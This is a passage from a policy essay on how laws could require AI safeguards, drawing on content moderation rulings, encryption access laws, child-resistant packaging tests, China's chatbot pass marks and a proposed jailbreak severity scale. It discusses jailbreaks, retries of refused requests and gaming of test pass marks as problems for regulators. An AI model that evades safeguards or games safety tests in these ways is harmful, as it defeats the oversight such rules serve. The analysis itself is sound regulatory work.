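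The regulator's more useful findings concern how platforms ran the checks. Two-thirds of the parents whose children still had accounts said the platform had not yet asked the child to verify their age, which is hard to blame on imperfect technology. Some platforms also let children repeat the same age check until they passed, and even a fairly accurate check will let many children through that way. A limit on attempts is easy to add, and a regulator can criticise a platform for not having one without deciding how accurate age checks should be. A regulator could likewise criticise an AI developer that lets one account try hundreds of variations on a refused request.

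Enforcement was slow. eSafety began investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube and hoped to decide on action by mid-2026. In eSafety's *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*, the commissioner told senators that she had no "fine-issuing button" and would have to prove systemic non-compliance in court. MLex (2026) reported in August that she had not yet started proceedings. Her office had told a Senate inquiry that it would probably lose such a case because it could not compel platforms or their age-check providers to hand over the key documents.

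The government responded with a plan to double the maximum fine from A$49.5 million to A$99 million and, more usefully, to let the regulator demand documents from platforms and third parties. This evidence would help the regulator test platforms' claims about their own systems, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Stronger powers and double the penalties for world-leading social media law*. By October, Australia was preparing to sue Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube (Stanciuc, 2026, *Social media ban*).

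Reddit and a local rights group have also challenged the law itself, arguing that it restricts young people's political communication. The High Court heard the case in November and will probably take months to decide, according to the Associated Press's *Australia argues in court that social media ban is needed to protect* (2026).

Part of this delay was avoidable. Under Article 17 and the British workplace safety law, the company has to prove that it did enough. Australia left the burden of proof with a regulator that could not obtain the evidence. A country that adopts a "reasonable steps" duty for AI safeguards without stronger powers to investigate should expect the same problem, since the developer holds nearly all the test results.

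### Checking before publication

The Court of Justice went much further in *Russmedia* (C-492/23), decided in December 2025. In 2018 somebody used Russmedia's Romanian classifieds site to post an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it less than an hour after she complained, but other websites had already copied it.

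An hour would have been fast enough under almost any of the laws above. But the woman relied on data protection law, and the Court held that Russmedia was jointly responsible with the advertiser for the personal data in the advertisement. It noted, among other things, that the site's terms let the company copy, change and pass on advertisements for its own purposes.

Before publication, the operator of such a marketplace must therefore identify advertisements that contain sensitive data, such as information about a person's sex life or health, and check whether the advertiser is the person described. If not, it must refuse the advertisement unless the advertiser can show that the person gave explicit consent or that another legal exception applies. The Court also held that the operator cannot avoid these duties by relying on the EU's liability exemption for companies that merely host other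 people's content.

This is not quite a duty of result, because the Court referred to "appropriate technical and organisational measures". In the Bulgarian tax agency case, it had interpreted the same language to mean that a breach does not by itself prove the measures were inadequate. But removing an illegal advertisement promptly is no longer enough, and a site that publishes one without checking will find it very hard to defend itself.

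A classifieds site can probably comply with the ruling by asking advertisers to identify themselves and rejecting those who refuse. Compliance would be much harder for a social network, where people often mention their friends' illnesses and relationships. A network that had to obtain proof of consent for each such post would probably block most of them. Lawyers disagree about whether the court's reasoning applies to social networks, since that reasoning partly depended on Russmedia's terms of use.

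### How much lawful content do platforms remove?

Fear of overblocking decided the Avia case and shaped the Article 17 ruling, so the quality of the evidence for it matters. The oldest evidence comes from covert tests. In 2004 the Dutch group Bits of Freedom posted a text by the nineteenth-century writer Multatuli, long out of copyright, on websites hosted by ten internet providers. It then complained in the name of an invented rightholder, and seven of the ten providers removed the text. The sample was tiny, but the removed material was known to be lawful, which most later research struggles to establish.

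*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a random sample from 108 million copyright removal requests, nearly all sent to Google's search engine. About 4% were fundamentally flawed because the material they targeted did not match the work they named. Almost 30% raised some question about their validity. These figures count flawed or questionable requests, some of which may not have led to removals.

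YouTube reported that rightholders made about 722 million claims through its copyright filter, Content ID, in the first half of 2021. Uploaders disputed only about 0.5% of them but won 60% of those disputes, which amounts to roughly two million mistaken claims. The true number could be much higher, because many people don't bother to object. Most claims, however, leave the video online and only redirect its advertising income.

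The evidence on whether NetzDG caused overblocking is mixed. In the first half of 2018, YouTube removed about 27% of the items reported under the law, Facebook 21% and Twitter 11%, so platforms were not removing everything that users reported. An evaluation for the German government in 2020 found no clear sign of widespread overblocking. But the companies first checked reported posts against their own rules, which ban a lot of lawful speech, so a platform could have tightened those rules in response to NetzDG without affecting these statistics.

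For *Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024), the think tank The Future of Free Speech collected comments from large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in France, Germany and Sweden, noted which ones later disappeared, and had lawyers assess their legality. Between 87.5% and 99.7% of the deleted comments were lawful, with the highest share on Facebook in Germany. A great deal of lawful speech is therefore lost, but the figures are weak evidence of the law's effect, because platforms also delete spam and insults for commercial reasons, and an outsider cannot tell whether the platform, the page's owner or the commenter removed a comment.

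Meta's policy change in 2025 gave unusually direct evidence of the tradeoff between mistaken removals and missed violations. In January it estimated that one or two of every ten removals were mistakes, and it stopped using automated systems to look for less serious violations. A few months later it reported about half as many mistakes in the United States, while bullying and harassment on Facebook rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% of content views to 0.07–0.08%. These are the company's own numbers, and it had political reasons to announce fewer removals. Still, they suggest that Meta had been removing many posts by mistake for a fairly small reduction in harmful content, at least in the less serious categories.

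Content moderation mandates also show that the difficulty of meeting an error limit depends on the denominator. Meta said that it removed less than 1% of the content people posted each day. If up to a fifth of those removals were wrong, it wrongly removed less than 0.2% of all posts. A statute that limited overblocking to 1% would be easy to satisfy if it meant 1% of all posts, and probably impossible if it meant 1% of removals. AI developers usually report the share of all traffic that their classifiers flag, which makes the classifiers look better than the share of flags that are wrong would.

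None of this research isolates the effect of a legal duty on overblocking, because platforms were already moderating heavily for their own reasons. The case against fines for single errors therefore still depends more on reasoning about incentives than on measurement.

### A model's answers are not its users' posts

Platforms store and distribute what their users write, whereas an AI developer's model composes the answer itself, so several of the platforms' protections apply less well to developers. The EU's hosting exemption covers information that a user provides, and a developer would struggle to argue that a user provided its model's instructions for making a poison. The ban on general monitoring also suits AI developers badly. It protects people from having a platform inspect everything they say to one another, but AI developers already run classifiers over entire conversations. A developer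 can always check an answer before anyone sees it, so in this respect it is closer to Russmedia than to a social network.

However, a developer cannot easily make the kind of check at issue in Russmedia. A marketplace can ask an advertiser to prove who is in a photograph, but a developer that checks who its users are still cannot check what they intend.

The argument against overblocking is also different for AI models. When a platform deletes a post, it silences someone who wanted to speak publicly, and European judges gave that great weight. A person whom a chatbot refuses can still speak freely and may get the answer elsewhere. Freedom of expression includes receiving information, but a claim to an answer from a private company's model is weaker than a claim to keep one's own words online. The better reason to limit overblocking by AI models is that refusals stop useful work in medicine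 and computer security. Courts may be less willing to infer a limit from constitutional rights than the Court of Justice was for uploads, so a legislature that wants one should write it into the statute.

Content moderation deadlines suit AI safeguards only in part. Under the Take It Down Act, a victim reports one image, and the platform can find identical copies with a digital fingerprint. A jailbreak is harder to block completely because it is a method, and attackers can keep rewording it. A law could fairly require a developer to block the reported prompts within 48 hours, but require only reasonable efforts against variations on them.

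The tolerance for single errors is the hardest part of content moderation mandates to transfer to AI safeguards. It makes sense for insults and pirated songs, because a platform handles millions of them and one mistake does limited damage. With biological weapons, a regulator cannot wait for a pattern of failures. But a failure can be systemic before it has hurt anyone. A universal jailbreak that a developer knows about and does not fix is a deficiency in the whole safeguard, even if only one person has used it.

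## What did encryption mandates show?

Since the 1990s, governments have asked technology companies for a way to read encrypted data without making it less secure for everyone else. Most specialists say nobody can guarantee this. Legislators writing content moderation laws could assume that filters existed and debate their errors, but those writing encryption laws had to allow for the possibility that no acceptable mechanism existed. They tried several kinds of clause, most of which an AI statute could borrow.

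### Access for the right people only

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. With end-to-end encryption, which Signal and WhatsApp use, only the devices of the people in a conversation hold the keys. The company that runs the service cannot read the messages, so it has little to hand over when the police present a warrant. Officials argue that a judge can authorise a search of a home or a parcel, and that messages should be no different.

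*Keys Under Doormats* (2015) gave three main reasons why requiring government access to encrypted data is dangerous. First, secure services delete keys soon after using them so that a thief who steals today's key cannot read last year's messages. A duty to keep access would reverse that practice. Second, extra access features make a system more complex, and complex systems have more flaws. Third, whoever holds the keys becomes an obvious target for hackers and foreign spies.

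Intruders have exploited access systems built for the police. In 2004 and 2005, somebody used the interception software in Vodafone's Greek network to tap about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, gave Canadian legislators two American examples, according to *加拿大 C-22 法案的參議院委員會審查與加密弱點的爭論* (2026). The National Security Agency found security holes in every wiretap-ready telephone switch it tested, and the China-linked group Salt Typhoon broke into US wiretapping systems.

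### Scanning before encryption

Client-side scanning works without a decryption key. Software on the phone checks each picture before the phone encrypts it, usually by computing a short code from the picture and comparing that code with the codes of known child abuse images. If the codes match, the software can alert the company or the police.

In *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), Abelson, Anderson and colleagues warned that client-side scanning, which compares codes computed from pictures on a user's device with a list of codes for banned images, can fail, that people can evade it, and that governments can abuse it. Offenders can alter an image until its code changes. Users cannot check what is on the list, so a government could add political material. A scanner that wrongly flagged one innocent picture in 100,000 would produce 10,000 false alarms a day on a service that carries a billion pictures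 a day.

Apple announced a system of this kind for iCloud photos in August 2021. Within weeks, researchers had extracted a version of its matching algorithm and produced two different pictures to which the algorithm assigned the same code. Apple said it had further checks to catch such cases, but it abandoned the plan in December 2022.

### The case for looking further

Some officials and researchers think the specialists gave up too early. In 2018 Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, suggested that a messaging company could silently add an investigator to a suspect's conversation while leaving the encryption intact. Critics answered that the company would have to make the app show users a false list of participants, so no user could trust it. In 2022 Levy and Robinson argued that engineers could reduce most of the risks of client-side scanning by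 combining several protections.

Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, proposed a narrower design in 2018 for locked phones that the police have already seized. The phone would release its passcode only to someone who had the manufacturer's authorisation and had been in physical possession of the phone for a set period, such as three days. Nobody could use this method remotely, or on millions of phones at once. The manufacturer would still have to protect the authorisation system for years, but a failure would do much less damage than a stolen master key for a messaging service.

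Specialists have shown that the designs they examined create serious risks, but they have not proved that safe access is impossible, because nobody can examine a design that doesn't exist yet. The practical disagreement is therefore about whether legislators should wait for a design. Neumann and colleagues want a concrete technical proposal first, whereas governments generally prefer to legislate for the result and leave the engineering to companies. The specialists have the better argument where a failure would expose everyone, but their argument is weaker for a design like Savage's, where an attacker needs physical possession of the phone.

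### Exempting what the company cannot do

The US Congress avoided much of this argument when it passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) in 1994. The act requires telephone companies to build networks that the police can tap, but a company has to decrypt a customer's communication only if it provided the encryption and has the information needed to undo it.

The exemption is clear, and a court can apply it without deciding whether safe access is possible. It also lets a company limit its duty by how it designs its product. That was acceptable for encryption, since customers gain security when the company holds no key. The same exemption would be a poor model for AI. If a statute excused developers from stopping misuse they could not detect, a developer could reduce its duty by not monitoring anyone.

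CALEA handles other technical difficulties better. A carrier can ask the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to decide whether compliance is "reasonably achievable", and the FCC has a year to decide. The FCC must consider public safety, cost and the security of communications that the police have no authority to intercept. A court can order compliance only if available technology makes it reasonably achievable, or would have made it so if the carrier had acted in time. A carrier therefore cannot let a deadline pass and then argue that it is too late to comply.

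Without a specific statute, a court may rely on a general one, as it did in Apple's 2016 dispute with the FBI. After an attack killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, the FBI wanted to open an attacker's iPhone. A magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would let agents guess the passcode without the phone erasing itself. She relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts require outsiders to help if the burden is not unreasonable.

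Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten people two to four weeks, a small burden for a company of its size. Its stronger argument was that the software would endanger other iPhones if it leaked, and that hundreds of similar requests would follow. The case depended partly on whether "burden" meant only Apple's own trouble or also the risk to its customers. A Brooklyn judge who ruled for Apple in a drug case that February was willing to count the harm to the security Apple promised its customers. The California court never decided the question, because the government withdrew in March after a third party unlocked the phone. An AI statute that excuses "unreasonable burden" should specify whose burden counts. Otherwise, a developer and a regulator could argue for years about whether it includes the burden on researchers whom a filter blocks.

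### Who decides what is feasible

Under the UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to help investigators. This can include removing encryption that the company itself applied. The Home Secretary must first consider the technical feasibility of complying, the cost, and the number of users. A senior judge must also approve the notice as necessary and proportionate. If the company asks for a review, the Home Secretary must consult that judge and a technical advisory board.

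These are real checks, but a minister who must consider feasibility can still give the notice while doubting that compliance is feasible. Australia's 2018 law is stricter on this point because the Attorney-General must be satisfied that compliance is practicable and technically feasible. In both countries, a member of the government that wants the access makes the first decision. CALEA's approach seems better because it gives that decision to the FCC, which does not run criminal investigations.

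The British notice to Apple is the best-known test of these powers. It concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional iCloud feature that keeps the encryption keys on users' devices. Apple responded in February 2025 by no longer offering the feature to new British users, according to Six Colors' *Finally, Apple can reveal the UK backdoor demand* (2026). Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports that, according to a court filing, the order would have applied to iCloud customers worldwide. American officials objected, and in August 2025 the US Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had dropped the demand. Newspapers then reported a second notice, limited to British users.

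The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears such cases, dismissed Apple's first claim, but Liberty (2026), a British civil rights group that is also challenging the notice power, announced in August that Apple had brought another. The government refused to confirm that any notice existed, but on November 19, 2026, the tribunal confirmed that Apple had received one (*Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others*, 2026). Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*, describe this as the first time a British court has publicly confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes. The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful, and Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, expects a hearing on this in the first half of 2027.

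Martin also reports the government's position that the notice only requires Apple to keep its existing ability to help the police. Apple appears to have complied by withdrawing the feature. Investigators kept their access, and ordinary British customers lost a protection that people elsewhere could still turn on in November. It is uncertain whether criminals lost it too. They can encrypt their own backups, but Levy and Robinson argued that criminals would not simply change services once they knew an access scheme existed.

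The law forbade Apple to discuss the notice, so for almost two years outside engineers could not properly examine the government's view of what was feasible. An AI regulator will sometimes have good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret, but it rarely needs to hide an order's existence, the safeguard it requires, or the reasons for believing that a developer can build it.

### A bar on side effects

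Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018 contains a more direct protection. A notice has no effect if it would require a company to build a "systemic weakness" or prevent the company from fixing one. The Act defines a systemic weakness as one that affects a whole class of technology. A weakness introduced only into one suspect's devices doesn't count unless it creates a material risk that an unauthorised person could access other people's information.

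The words "whole class" are the weakest part of this definition. A class might be all smartphones, all iPhones or every phone with one version of an operating system, and the broader the class, the more damage a notice could do without affecting the whole class. The reference to material risk is more useful because almost any new access feature creates some risk, so a ban on every increase in risk would have prohibited nearly every notice.

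A company that objects to a notice ordering a new capability can ask for an assessment by a retired senior judge and a technical expert with a security clearance. The Attorney-General must consider their report but does not have to follow it. When Australia's independent monitor of security laws reviewed the Act in 2020, no one had yet used the power to order a new capability, so there was no ruling under the test to settle what a class is.

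Canada is about to adopt a similar test. The government proposed access powers in Bill C-2 in 2025, and a revised version, Bill C-22, passed the House of Commons in June 2026. The bill would let ministers require a very wide range of online services to build access capabilities. Companies would be excused if complying introduced a "systemic vulnerability". *Senate committee review of Canada's Bill C-22* (2026) reports the government's view that the bill therefore requires no backdoors.

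The Commons improved the exemption in June. Lyn, Reardon and Nesbitt (2026), in *Decrypting Bill C-22, Part III*, explain that it originally applied only if compliance "would require" a vulnerability, and now applies if compliance "would have the effect of requiring" one. The difference matters because an order might never mention encryption but still ask for readable messages within 24 hours, which some services can provide only by weakening their encryption. Lyn and colleagues still think the bill leaves gaps. Its clause on decryption may protect end-to-end encryption but does little for the encryption between a person's browser and a website.

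On December 3 the Senate rejected an amendment that would have prevented the government from using this part of the bill to make companies decrypt information or weaken any electronic protection. *I Obviously Believe It Can* (Geist, 2026) recounts how one senator argued both that the amendment would undermine police access and that it was unnecessary because the bill did not touch end-to-end encryption. Asked whether both could be true, he said he believed so. If the bill does leave end-to-end encryption alone, a sentence confirming this would not have reduced police access.

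Supporters also pointed out that the decryption clause follows CALEA. Geist replies that CALEA excludes messaging services, which the Canadian bill covers. The Senate passed the bill 58 to 6 with other amendments, so it has returned to the Commons. Signal has told both houses that it would leave Canada rather than compromise its service.

The European Court of Human Rights has applied a limit on side effects without such a clause. In 2017, Russia's security service ordered Telegram to help decrypt the messages of six terrorism suspects. Telegram refused, saying it could not do this for its end-to-end encrypted chats without weakening them for everyone. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the court accepted this and held that a duty to decrypt such messages was disproportionate because it risked forcing providers to weaken encryption for all users. Russia had already left the Council of Europe,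 so the judgment matters mainly for the 46 remaining members, including the UK. A government that could demonstrate a method affecting only the suspects would have a much better case, because the ruling depended on the harm to other people.

### A power that waits for the technology

Section 121 of the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom require a service to use "accredited technology" to find child abuse material, including in private messages. Ofcom, or somebody it appoints, must first accredit the technology as meeting minimum accuracy standards that the government has approved. WhatsApp and Signal said they would rather leave Britain than scan encrypted messages. In September 2023, shortly before the bill passed, the minister Lord Parkinson told the House of Lords that Ofcom could impose this requirement only where it was technically feasible, and could not require technology that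 did not exist.

Parliament did not add the minister's promise about feasibility to section 121. British courts can consult a minister's statement when a statute is ambiguous, but a clause in the Act would have protected companies more firmly. The Act does include the accreditation requirement, but it covers only accuracy. A scanner could recognise abuse images very reliably and still make every phone easier to hack. Ofcom would have to address that risk separately when it decides whether a notice is proportionate.

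The power is also less dormant than the minister's promise suggests. Ofcom can order a company to use its "best endeavours" to develop or find suitable technology, rather than requiring a finished product, so an industry cannot avoid the duty by declining to develop any. An AI law could likewise suspend a duty to use a safeguard but require research on it immediately, provided the legislature specified how much research was enough.

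The European Union has had more trouble agreeing on what to require. In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order services to search for child abuse material, even in encrypted messages. The member states and the European Parliament are still negotiating. Companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft scan unencrypted messages voluntarily, under a temporary exception to EU privacy law. The previous exception expired in April 2026. In July the EU adopted a new one, which runs until April 3, 2028 and does not apply to end-to-end encrypted messages, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026).

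Negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the permanent law too. But a leaked proposal from Ireland, which currently chairs the member states' negotiations, would delete the explicit protection for encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026). The German Bar Association warns that this could allow client-side scanning. Breyer (2026), a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the plan, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. The next talks are due on December 8.

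Permitting a safeguard is more modest than requiring it, but can be useful when nobody knows whether the technology is good enough to require. A legislature might, for example, let AI developers share information about suspicious accounts despite privacy rules, then decide from the results whether to make sharing compulsory. Permission still needs limits, because people lose the same privacy when a company chooses to scan their messages as when the law requires it to.

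### Weakening a protection or adding one

Encryption mandates require a company to weaken an existing protection. If a messaging service builds an access mechanism and criminals steal it, every user is worse off than before. AI mandates require a company to add a protection, and if somebody jailbreaks the model, the public is usually no worse off than if it had no safeguard. A safeguard that might fail can therefore be worth requiring for AI, even when an access mechanism that might fail would not be worth the risk. The main exception is a safeguard that creates false confidence, such as a filter that a regulator trusts enough to allow the release of a dangerous model.

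An AI statute would also have to prohibit different side effects, mainly overblocking and the loss of privacy when a company reads its users' conversations to detect misuse. A duty to monitor accounts could turn an AI mandate into an encryption mandate, because some services are designed so that the operator cannot read what people ask a model, and the duty could force them to abandon that design. A drafter who wants to protect these services should say so, and accept that the services would have to rely more on refusal training or on filters that leave no readable record.

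Both kinds of mandate require a mechanism that blocks only the wrong people. An access system has to distinguish a detective with a warrant from a spy with a stolen password, while an AI filter has to judge what a user intends with nothing like a warrant to check. Programmes that give vetted users access to more dangerous models most resemble the encryption problem because they depend on credentials that somebody can steal. For those programmes, a legislature could borrow the idea behind Savage's design and limit what one stolen credential can unlock, for example by restricting each account to one project and requiring a second person to approve unusual requests.

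## Can the law set a measured pass mark instead?

A legislature could set a pass mark for AI safeguards, as Britain does for software that scans private messages. A safeguard would have to reach a measured level of performance in a specified test, and the law would openly accept some failures. American medicine bottles have had to pass such a test since the 1970s, and Chinese chatbots now have one too. But a bottle cap only has to withstand small children, while an AI safeguard has to withstand adults who study it and share what they find.

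### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, which settle the details of a requirement in advance, from standards, which leave them to a judge. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow compared the two mainly by cost. Rules cost more to write because the legislature or agency has to do the research first. Standards cost more to use because every driver has to predict what a court would consider excessive, and the court then has to decide. A rule therefore makes more sense when the same situation will come up many times.

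AI safeguards fit this reasoning only partly. Models answer an enormous number of requests, but few companies build the most capable ones, and the best defences change within months. An agency could spend two years setting a pass mark that is out of date by the time it takes effect. On the other hand, a vague standard can push a developer into blocking far too much, and with a pass mark the developer would at least know when its safeguards were strict enough.

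### Packaging that some children can open

Under the Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970, American regulators require child-resistant packaging for aspirin, most prescription drugs taken by mouth and many household chemicals. The Act defines this as packaging that is significantly difficult for children under five to open, and it expressly does not require the packaging to stop every child.

The regulations define this standard numerically. A tester gives the package to pairs of children aged 42 to 51 months, who have five minutes to open it. The tester then demonstrates how it opens, tells any children who haven't used their teeth that they may, and gives them another five minutes. At least 85% of the children must fail to open the package before the demonstration, and at least 80% must still not have opened it by the end. Testing starts with 50 children and, if the result is close,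 expands to as many as 200. In a test of 200 children, up to 30 may open the package before the demonstration and up to 40 in total.

In tests of blister packs, a child who gets out a single pill usually doesn't count as a failure. It counts only if the child gets out enough pills to risk serious harm, or more than eight, whichever is fewer. An AI test needs a similar definition of failure, because an answer can contain one harmless fragment of a dangerous method or the whole method.

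The regulations also include a test for adults, because a package that nobody could open would pass the children's test. At least 90% of a panel of 100 people aged 50 to 70 must open the package within five minutes, then open it again and close it properly within one minute. Until the Consumer Product Safety Commission changed the rules in 1995, the adults in the test were between 18 and 45. Many older people struggled with packages that had passed, and some left the caps off. Patients can also ask a pharmacist for an ordinary cap, much as a vetted researcher can ask for a model with fewer safeguards.

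Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the Commission, estimated in 1996 that the packaging had reduced child deaths from oral prescription drugs by up to 45%, or about 460 deaths between 1974 and 1992. In 1984, the economist W. Kip Viscusi had found no clear benefit for aspirin, and suspected that parents trusted the caps and became careless with bottles. Rodgers's conclusion is probably closer to the truth, because he had many more years of data and estimated in a later study that aspirin deaths had fallen by 34%. But Viscusi's worry also applies to AI, since a company that has passed an official test may become less careful about monitoring.

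A cap that one child in five can open still saves lives because it delays children, and accidental poisonings often happen during a few minutes without an adult nearby. An AI safeguard could likewise delay a user until account monitoring catches the attempt. The comparison is otherwise less encouraging for AI, because four-year-olds are about as good at opening bottles as they were in 1974, so the test has needed little change to keep up with them, and a child who succeeds endangers only one household.

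### China's percentages

China's internet regulator first proposed something close to a guarantee. Its draft rules for generative AI, published in April 2023, required generated content to be true and accurate. The final measures, issued that July, replaced this duty of result with a duty of conduct, requiring providers to take effective steps to make content more accurate and reliable.

Technical documents then supplied the numbers. The current one, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect on November 1, 2025, as GB/T 45654-2025. The "T" means the standard is recommended, not compulsory, but officials can use it when they decide whether to register a service that could influence public opinion.

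| What the test measures | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum number drawn at random | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable output | 2,000 | 1,000 | at least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | at most 5% refused |

Testers must check the 90% figure both by hand and with software, and renew all three banks at least monthly. The figure applies to the model's output before any further processing, so a provider's output filters don't count towards it.

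Only the 90% mark appears in the main text, which sets no number for refusals. It requires the model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously invite illegal content, and to answer all others. No model could meet that requirement if it were read literally. The two refusal rates come from an appendix of reference methods, which lets testers allow a set rate of errors.

The questions a model should answer must cover subjects including China's political system, history, beliefs and heroes. This test discourages cautious companies from having their chatbots refuse every question about the government. It works like the adult panel for bottle caps, and few Western AI rules have an equivalent.

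These marks reveal little about the most serious dangers. The appendix lists 31 risks, from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system to revealing trade secrets, but has no separate entry for help with biological weapons or hacking. The translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also say it is unclear how far China can enforce the stricter requirements, given how fiercely its AI companies compete.

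### A detector for drunk drivers

A percentage that sounds strict can be far too lenient when the thing to detect is rare. Section 24220 of the US infrastructure act of 2021 requires the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to mandate technology in new passenger cars that detects an impaired driver without the driver doing anything, and prevents or limits driving if it does. The detection must be accurate, but Congress did not specify how accurate.

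NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, puts the number of car trips in the United States at 227 billion a year. It also cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. At those rates, a detector that was right 99.9% of the time about drunk and sober drivers alike would miss about 127,000 drunk trips a year. It would also wrongly interrupt about 227 million sober trips (0.1% of roughly 226.9 billion), nearly one for every licensed driver. Almost two-thirds of its alarms would be false. NHTSA expects only "millions to tens of millions" of errors at that level of accuracy, which is too low given its own figures.

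A detector that never went off would do even better by this measure, because it would be right about every sober driver and therefore on 99.94% of all trips. It would satisfy a law that required 99.9% overall accuracy. So would an AI classifier that never blocked anything, if only one request in 10,000 is malicious. A statute therefore has to limit missed harm and overblocking separately.

Even 227 million false alarms might be worth accepting to prevent drunk-driving deaths. NHTSA counted 12,429 deaths in crashes with a drunk driver in 2023 and valued the loss at about $165 billion. If the detectors prevented all of those deaths, the benefit would outweigh the harm as long as each false alarm cost society less than around $700 on average. Most would cost far less, but a few would strand someone on the way to a hospital, and many angry owners would try to switch the device off.

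NHTSA has not written the rule, which was due in November 2024. The act allows up to three more years, and the February report gives no date. According to the agency, no technology in production can passively measure whether a driver is over the limit, and it knows of none that is claimed to come close to 99.9%. In June, the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) replied in its *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026) that the technology already exists. Both can be right, because a sensor that works in a trial may not be good enough for every car in the country. The mandate still has support in Congress, where the House rejected an attempt to cut off its funding in January, The Dallas Express reported.

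NHTSA also needs a test specific enough that a carmaker can know in advance whether its car will pass, because American vehicle safety law requires one. The agency can't test prototype cars with thousands of drunk people. It has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath, but it still has to validate the device, and no production car has a suitable sensor to try it on.

### Grading jailbreaks by severity

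Another approach is to measure how bad each failure is. The June dispute over Fable 5 was partly about whether the reported jailbreak was serious, and there was no agreed way to judge. On June 30 Anthropic proposed a common severity scale. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares it with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) that security teams use for software flaws.

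Anthropic's detailed draft covers only jailbreaks for hacking and scores them on four criteria. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. Breadth is the number of tasks or targets it works on. Ease of weaponization is how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack, and discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn of it.

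The scorer adds the four scores and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Reviewers may raise the calculated level but never lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak exposed a grave flaw in widely used software, if nobody could fix it soon, or if it became more dangerous when combined with another. Reviewers need this discretion because adding scores can understate a technique that works only once but does enormous damage.

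The measure of capability gain is the most questionable part. Anthropic illustrates it with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would rate as severe, but the same jailbreak today would rate CJS-0 because every scanner finds the flaw. That makes sense for old flaws, but the comparison also covers other companies' public models, so one developer with poor safeguards could lower the rating for jailbreaks of everyone else's models. The method also suits Anthropic. Eight other models had reproduced the code in Amazon's report, so that jailbreak would probably have scored at or near zero.

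The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a version in November. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as a CVSS-style system based on capability gains, scope and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy. Competing companies support the scale, so it is less tailored to one company's legal defence, but they share an interest in low scores.

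Anthropic intends the levels to let developers and governments discuss a jailbreak in the same terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers dispute the severity of reported jailbreaks, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't promise to act. A shared scale settles only the first complaint, and only if someone other than the developer does the scoring. To address the others, a law would have to require a response at each level, such as fixing the jailbreak by a deadline or reporting it to the regulator.

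### Averages and retakes

Unlike a severity scale, which applies after a safeguard has failed, a pass mark is supposed to show beforehand that the safeguard is good enough. But under China's figures, a model could have a high average refusal rate and still fail completely on one risk. The test bank must contain at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, including at least 20 on each of 17 risks. Suppose a bank of 500 has only 20 questions on the promotion of terrorism. A model could answer all 20, refuse the other 480, and still have a refusal rate of 96%. It would pass most random draws of 300 questions.

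A separate pass mark for each category fixes this, but small categories give unreliable results. A model that refuses 95% of the questions on a subject has about a 36% chance of refusing all 20 questions in a random sample (0.95²⁰). For a category like biological weapons, a regulator needs hundreds of questions, and probably also a rule that a single sufficiently detailed answer fails the model, whatever its average.

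Retakes weaken any pass mark. A model that refuses 93% of dangerous questions has about a 10% chance of scoring at least 95% on a fresh set of 300. If its developer can try ten times and submit the best result, the chance rises to roughly two in three. Regulators can prevent this quite easily by counting every attempt.

Scoring also introduces errors. The benchmark group MLCommons uses an AI judge to decide whether answers are safe, and in its first jailbreak test the judge had a false safe rate of 17.1% and a false unsafe rate of 29.7%. Errors that large make it impossible to distinguish a model that scores 92% from one that scores 95%. Human graders can do better, as reflected in China's manual check, but they cost more and also disagree with each other.

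### Training to the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a company cheating on a numerical test. Their software recognised laboratory emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

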